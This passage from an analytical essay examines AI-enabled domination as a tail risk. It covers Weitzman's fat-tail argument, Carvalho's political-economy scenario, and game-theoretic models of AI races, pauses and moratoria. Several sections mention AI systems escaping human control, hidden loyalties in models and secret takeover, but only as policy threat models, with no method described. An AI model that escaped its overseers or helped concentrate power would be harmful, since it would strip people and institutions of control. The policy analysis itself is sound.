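Irreversibility adds to the harm because people cannot correct the mistake. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year lasts 50 years on average. If AI cut that chance to 0.1 per cent, the average would be 1,000 years, and the expected harm would be about twenty times as great. In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, Cibralic (2026) argues that catastrophic, irreversible risk should rule out some strategies before a leader weighs national interests. This rule avoids spurious calculations, but it gives little guidance if racing and holding back could both end in an irreversible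 catastrophe.

### Weitzman's argument about fat tails

These calculations assume that we know roughly how bad the worst outcome would be. The economist Martin Weitzman studied the case where we don't in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). The paper is about global warming, but it lists "runaway computer systems" among a handful of threats whose worst cases might be comparable.

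A probability distribution has a fat tail if, as outcomes get more extreme, their probability falls more slowly than exponentially. Suppose a harm of size 1 has a 10 per cent chance, a harm of size 10 has a 1 per cent chance, a harm of size 100 has a 0.1 per cent chance, and so on. Each step adds 0.1 to the expected harm, so the total keeps growing as long as the list continues. If the probability fell a hundredfold at each step instead, the total would never exceed about 0.11.

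Weitzman argued that limited experience by itself makes the tails of a probability distribution fatter, and nobody has observed even one superintelligence. If measurements follow a bell curve with a known average and spread, the chance of a result five standard deviations above the average is about one in 3.5 million. If the spread has to be estimated from three measurements, the chance of a result five estimated standard deviations above the average is about one in 130, because the true spread may be much larger than the estimate.

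He combined this with the assumption that losses hurt more and more as people approach destitution, and proved that the expected loss then has no upper limit, so ordinary cost-benefit analysis no longer works. He called this result the dismal theorem. It holds only if prior knowledge does not limit the total damage. If a risk can destroy only a small part of what a society has, its fat tail matters much less.

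Nordhaus showed with a simpler model that fat tails are not enough. Let c be what people have left to live on after a disaster. Near zero, the probability of each value of c is proportional to c^k, where a smaller k means a fatter tail, and α (alpha) measures how strongly people dislike large losses. The expected loss is finite if

k + 2 > α

It is finite if k is 1.5 and α is 2.5, but infinite if k is 1 and α is 3.5. Nordhaus also objected that the infinite case requires absurd behaviour, since a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid however small the chance of a collision. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* similarly objects that the extreme conclusion disappears once there is a limit on how much an extra dollar can be worth to anyone.

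Weitzman had already argued that such limits make the answer finite but leave it dependent on a number nobody knows. In one of his examples, a society faces a 0.5 per cent chance of a catastrophe that would end all life. If it values its survival at 1,000 times its annual consumption, it would give up about 83 per cent of that consumption to remove the risk. At 100 times, it would give up about 33 per cent.

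The theorem's condition does not hold for the extreme scenario in one society over thirty years, because the number of people and the length of time are limited and most of those people would survive. A permanent world dictatorship comes closer to meeting the condition, because nobody knows how long it could last. Uncertainty about the size of a harm still matters when the theorem does not apply. If the extreme scenario is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000 times as bad as the moderate one, its expected harm should be based on the average, which is 505 times as bad. At a 1 per cent probability, it would then outweigh the 30 per cent chance of the moderate harm by about 17 to 1.

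Nordhaus suggests testing whether a plan changes as the assumed worst case becomes more extreme. Planners who want to keep buildings away from an earthquake fault can work out a safe distance for the worst earthquake in a hundred years, then in a thousand, then in ten thousand. If the distance levels off, they can plan without knowing the worst case exactly. Similarly, if protecting elections and courts from a thirty-year AI-enabled dictatorship requires the same safeguards as protecting them from a thousand-year one, a government could choose those safeguards without knowing how long a dictatorship could last.

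### An economist's version of the tail

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) treats concentrated power as a tail risk. He contrasts this with earlier economic work on AI, which mostly considered lower wages and lost jobs. His scenario begins with AGI and doesn't require a superintelligence or a single dominant nation.

Three processes make the outcome extreme. First, governments under pressure from foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules, and the companies absorb much of the world economy and become part of the security state. The companies could then harm a country by cutting off its access to AI. Second, leaders who no longer need people as workers or soldiers lose their reason to pay for schools or tolerate democracy. Third, people stop learning skills that machines have made unprofitable, which makes them even easier to replace.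 Carvalho thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

Carvalho describes extraordinary consequences as possible "however unlikely", but also thinks explosively bad outcomes are becoming more likely. Both can be true, since a probability can rise from 1 per cent to 3 per cent and still be small. As his scenario illustrates, a society could lose control of its institutions without being conquered. The leading companies could absorb much of the world economy only if they kept competitors out, and Carvalho acknowledges that this depends on how easily and cheaply others could catch up. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best proprietary ones, which makes this part of the scenario less likely for now. But however many companies competed, leaders could still stop needing workers and soldiers, and people could stop learning skills.

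### Pascal's mugging

Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous harms can seem to justify anything. In the thought experiment Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger asks a man for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him a vast number of extra days of life. The man doesn't believe it, but however small a chance he gives the promise, the stranger can name a number of days large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

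Philosophers call a general willingness to accept such bets fanaticism, and it is hard to avoid. Suppose a person can save one life for certain, or accept a 99 per cent chance of saving a million. The second option looks better. But if the person keeps trading this way, each time accepting 99 per cent of the previous chance in return for vastly more lives, after 1,000 steps the chance of saving anyone is about one in 23,000. To stop at any step, they have to say that no gain, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that every theory either favours such reckless bets, is timid in this way, or violates the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

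A government can act on a 1 per cent risk without settling how much weight tiny chances of extreme outcomes deserve. People routinely insure against risks that small, and thirty years of domination over a large country would be bad enough to justify precautions. It is much harder to defend the claim that a one in a billion chance deserves most of the world's attention because a dictatorship might last a million years. The same reasoning could also support the opposite policy, since a world authority set up to prevent domination has some tiny chance of becoming a permanent dictatorship itself.

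Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe* objects that anyone who applied Weitzman's argument to daily life would never get out of bed, for fear of slipping in the shower. Weitzman answers that evidence limits our estimates of some dangers much more than others. Astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Countless genetic mutations have arisen through evolution, which gives some reason to think that modified crops will not overrun wild plants. Superintelligence has no comparable record, so by this standard it deserves more caution than asteroids. Weitzman, however, considered climate change far more worrying than the other threats on his list.

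### Unlimited powers and neglected harms

Fearon objects to the powers people attribute to AI. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he compares some debates about AGI to Calvinball, a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* in which the players make up the rules as they go. One person suggests that AGI could hack a country's nuclear command system, and another replies that the country could disconnect the system from outside networks. The first then says AGI could brainwash the officers who run it. If someone proposes smuggling nuclear weapons past a perfect missile shield, the reply is that AGI will detect the smugglers.

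Fearon argues that if AGI had such powers, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, by force if necessary. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. This is a good objection to arguments that add a new power whenever someone finds a defence, since each added power makes the scenario less probable and should lower the estimate. The objection is weaker against a specific claim backed by evidence, such as that AI could read every message in a country.

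Attention is also limited, and officials who spend a year planning for a foreign superintelligence cannot spend that year on disease surveillance. Fearon would worry first about AI that helps terrorists make biological weapons and helps small groups spread distrust. Carvalho thinks fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed the political and economic dangers. The tradeoff becomes more serious as the extreme scenario gets more attention. The first ten specialists on AI-enabled coups in a government probably find important gaps nobody has considered, but the thousandth would probably do more good elsewhere.

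### Why some people think "tail" understates the danger

For people who expect an intelligence explosion soon, the extreme scenario is a serious possibility. Someone who gives an explosion an 80 per cent chance, and each of the five premises an 80 per cent chance of holding if it happens, would give the scenario a probability of about 26 per cent. Aschenbrenner's account of how a lead of months could become decisive would support such estimates, as would the recent record of AI forecasting, in which most people underestimated progress.

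The label "tail risk" can also affect what governments do. Weitzman criticised economists for ignoring outcomes below some arbitrary probability, as if a small, uncertain probability were zero. Even officials who take tail risks seriously tend to think of insurance, which leaves the main plan unchanged. But a family facing a 26 per cent chance of a devastating flood would think about moving house, and a government facing a 26 per cent chance of foreign domination might reasonably give up much economic growth for a treaty that prevented it.

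In the same collection as Fearon, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, writes that an international crisis or something worse is "likely the default outcome" of current approaches to AI. He expects rivalry to make companies and governments cut corners on safety and security, and says this is already happening. Many such crises would not involve domination by one nation, and a war over AI might prevent it. But anyone who accepts his view has reason to doubt that moderate outcomes are the norm.

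The word "tail" seems even less appropriate for the domestic version, which doesn't require a government to defeat anyone abroad. In a country with weak courts and a president who already controls the news, someone could reasonably think AI-assisted domination was the most likely outcome.

The estimate of 26 per cent is only as good as the figures behind it, and 80 per cent looks too high for the probability of advantage while nuclear-armed rivals are only months behind. But the estimate isn't irrational, and calling the scenario a tail risk doesn't refute it, since whether it is one is what's in dispute. The estimate depends heavily on an intelligence explosion, so evidence about whether one will happen should change a government's plans more than any argument about the term "tail risk".

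### How fear of domination can make a race worse

Even a mistaken belief in the scenario can do harm. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, points out that stability depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government that wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear weapons may attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes crisis exercises in which participants imagined that China had reached AGI first. Their views on how much this advantage mattered affected how seriously they considered responses that might help American AI but destabilise relations with China.

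*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for a race are also the best reasons to avoid one. It grants the two assumptions that motivate a race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and want to survive. A country could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals did not see the danger, it could hide the project, or its rivals thought they might win. If the rivals do not see the danger, there is no race to win. Hiding a project that needs enormous data centres is very difficult. And if the rivals think they might win, the race is so close that any country that slows down for safety could lose.

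A country that avoided war would still have to keep control of the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would most likely require a sudden leap in capability, which would leave the least time to check whether the system was obedient. If it did obey, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's courts and voters, so an American project to defend democracy could end democracy in the United States.

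They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. This table gives one country's payoffs, using their illustrative numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 1 + p. Holding back is better if p is above 1/9, so inspections would not have to be perfect. But if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, p would have to be above 1/2. If it were worth more than 10, the country would race whatever it expected its rival to do.

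The argument is strongest against someone who wants to race because they think superintelligence would be decisive, and weaker against a government that only wants better AI for its army and economy. In the argument, concentrated power at home is a loss, though the leader who would hold it might see it as a gain. On verification, Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that more efficient algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make a secret project harder to detect.

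### A model of racing against a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* calculates when it is rational for a state to pause rather than race. In its model, two states each choose one or the other. A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when W is 1. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states get −C. The chance of this is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused.

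Suppose the two are equally capable, W is 1, and it is fairly clear what it takes to build superintelligence. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely, which is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82 per cent, so its average payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × C)

This comes to 0.57 if C is 1, so the state does better by racing, and 0.45 if C is 2, so it does better by pausing. The break-even point is about 1.6, which means a state will keep to a joint pause if it thinks losing control would be at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good.

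Pausing while the rival races is much harder to justify. The rival would probably win, so a state that paused alone would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 15 per cent to about 12, while its own chance of winning would fall from 50 per cent to 18. Pausing alone makes sense only if C is above about 8.9. Between 1.6 and 8.9, it is stable for both states to race and also for both to pause, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. The paper's formulas give the following break-even values of C for equally capable states.

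| Assumptions | Pausing pays if the rival pauses | Pausing pays even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Loser gets nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Loser gets 30 per cent of the winner's payoff | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Loser gets nothing, more technological uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Fear of the extreme scenario therefore makes restraint harder. A state that expects the winner to dominate it will set W close to 1, which doubles how harmful losing control must be for a joint pause to hold. Fear of losing control makes restraint easier. A warning that superintelligence would give its owner total power could weaken or strengthen restraint, depending on whether listeners worry more that a foreign state will own it or that no one will.

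The model has only two states and one decision, whereas real governments can change course and must win elections. If both states pause in the model, one of them still wins safely, so a pause is more like very careful development than a permanent ban. Two of the model's creators work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned to prohibit superintelligence, though anyone can check the arithmetic.

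A RAND model reaches a similar condition. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, suppose that the first country to build AGI gets A, the other gets B, and rushing costs both of them c. If only one country rushes, the careful one has a chance x of finishing first. Rushing is then always the better choice if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

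Suppose A is 10, c is 2 and x is 0.2. If the loser gets 6, the left side is 1.2 and restraint can last. If the loser expects to get only 1, the left side is 2.7 and both countries rush, even though the risk is the same. In a version with repeated decisions, restraint is easier to sustain if careful development pays well in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. The agreement between these models is not strong evidence, because each assumes that some of the danger is shared. They show what restraint depends on, but not whether American or Chinese leaders see the dangers as shared.

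### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller propose a "Rideout" strategy, in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt, develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options open as possible. The aim is neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down. Their inspiration is the Cold War, when strategic developments helped stabilise the nuclear rivalry.

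In the models, this strategy makes losing less terrible. A country that could survive second place would have less reason to rush or to attack a rival's data centres. The strategy would also need less trust than a moratorium, because each country could protect itself without inspecting the other. But better defences don't stop a company from losing control of its AI or protect citizens from their own government. Some of the countermeasures might also look like preparations for an attack. Katzke and Futerman's approach deals more directly with loss of control, but only if the states can agree and keep checking on each other. A government could pursue both, since the countermeasures would also be useful if a treaty collapsed.

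### Measures that help either way

People who disagree about the extreme outcome can still agree on a measure that is worthwhile under moderate ones. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the competition between nations is partly a marathon, in which they accumulate the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that recovers quickly from failures can gain an advantage over one that merely builds the best model. Backup systems that keep hospitals open during an outage would also make it harder for a foreign supplier to coerce the country.

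Other measures reduce one danger and increase another.

| Measure | Effect on the extreme scenario | Effect on other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Checking models for hidden loyalties | Makes a secret takeover harder | Can also reveal sabotage and ordinary faults |
| Backup suppliers, and staff who can work without AI | Weakens a foreign supplier's hold | Limits damage from outages |
| Releasing model weights | Helps other countries keep up | Gives criminals and terrorists better tools |
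| Monitoring everyone's use of AI | Gives a government more control over its people | May stop some attacks |
| Combining a country's AI companies into one project | Puts a larger lead in fewer hands | May improve security and reduce corner-cutting |
| A long moratorium | Prevents it for as long as the moratorium holds | Delays new medicines and economic growth |

The first two measures look worthwhile at almost any plausible probability of the extreme scenario, provided they are not too expensive. Judging the rest requires estimating how likely and how bad that scenario is. Suppose a measure cut the chance of the extreme scenario from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent but raised the chance of a moderate harm from 30 per cent to 33 per cent. It would reduce expected harm only if the extreme scenario were more than six times as bad as the moderate harm. If the extreme scenario's probability were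 instead 10 per cent and the measure still halved it, the measure would reduce expected harm even if the extreme scenario were slightly less bad than the moderate harm.

Competition policy, Carvalho's preferred remedy, also involves a trade-off, because several companies are less likely than one to control a country's economy or government but may cut more corners on safety to stay ahead of each other. Common safety rules would reduce that risk, provided the companies could not avoid them by keeping their best models for internal use.

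Governments can also prepare for a costly measure without adopting it yet. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes setting thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous. If companies crossed one, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Setting the thresholds would do little harm if progress slowed. But officials would have to agree on them, and learn how to tell when companies had crossed them, before an intelligence explosion began, because a government that waited for proof might have only weeks to act.
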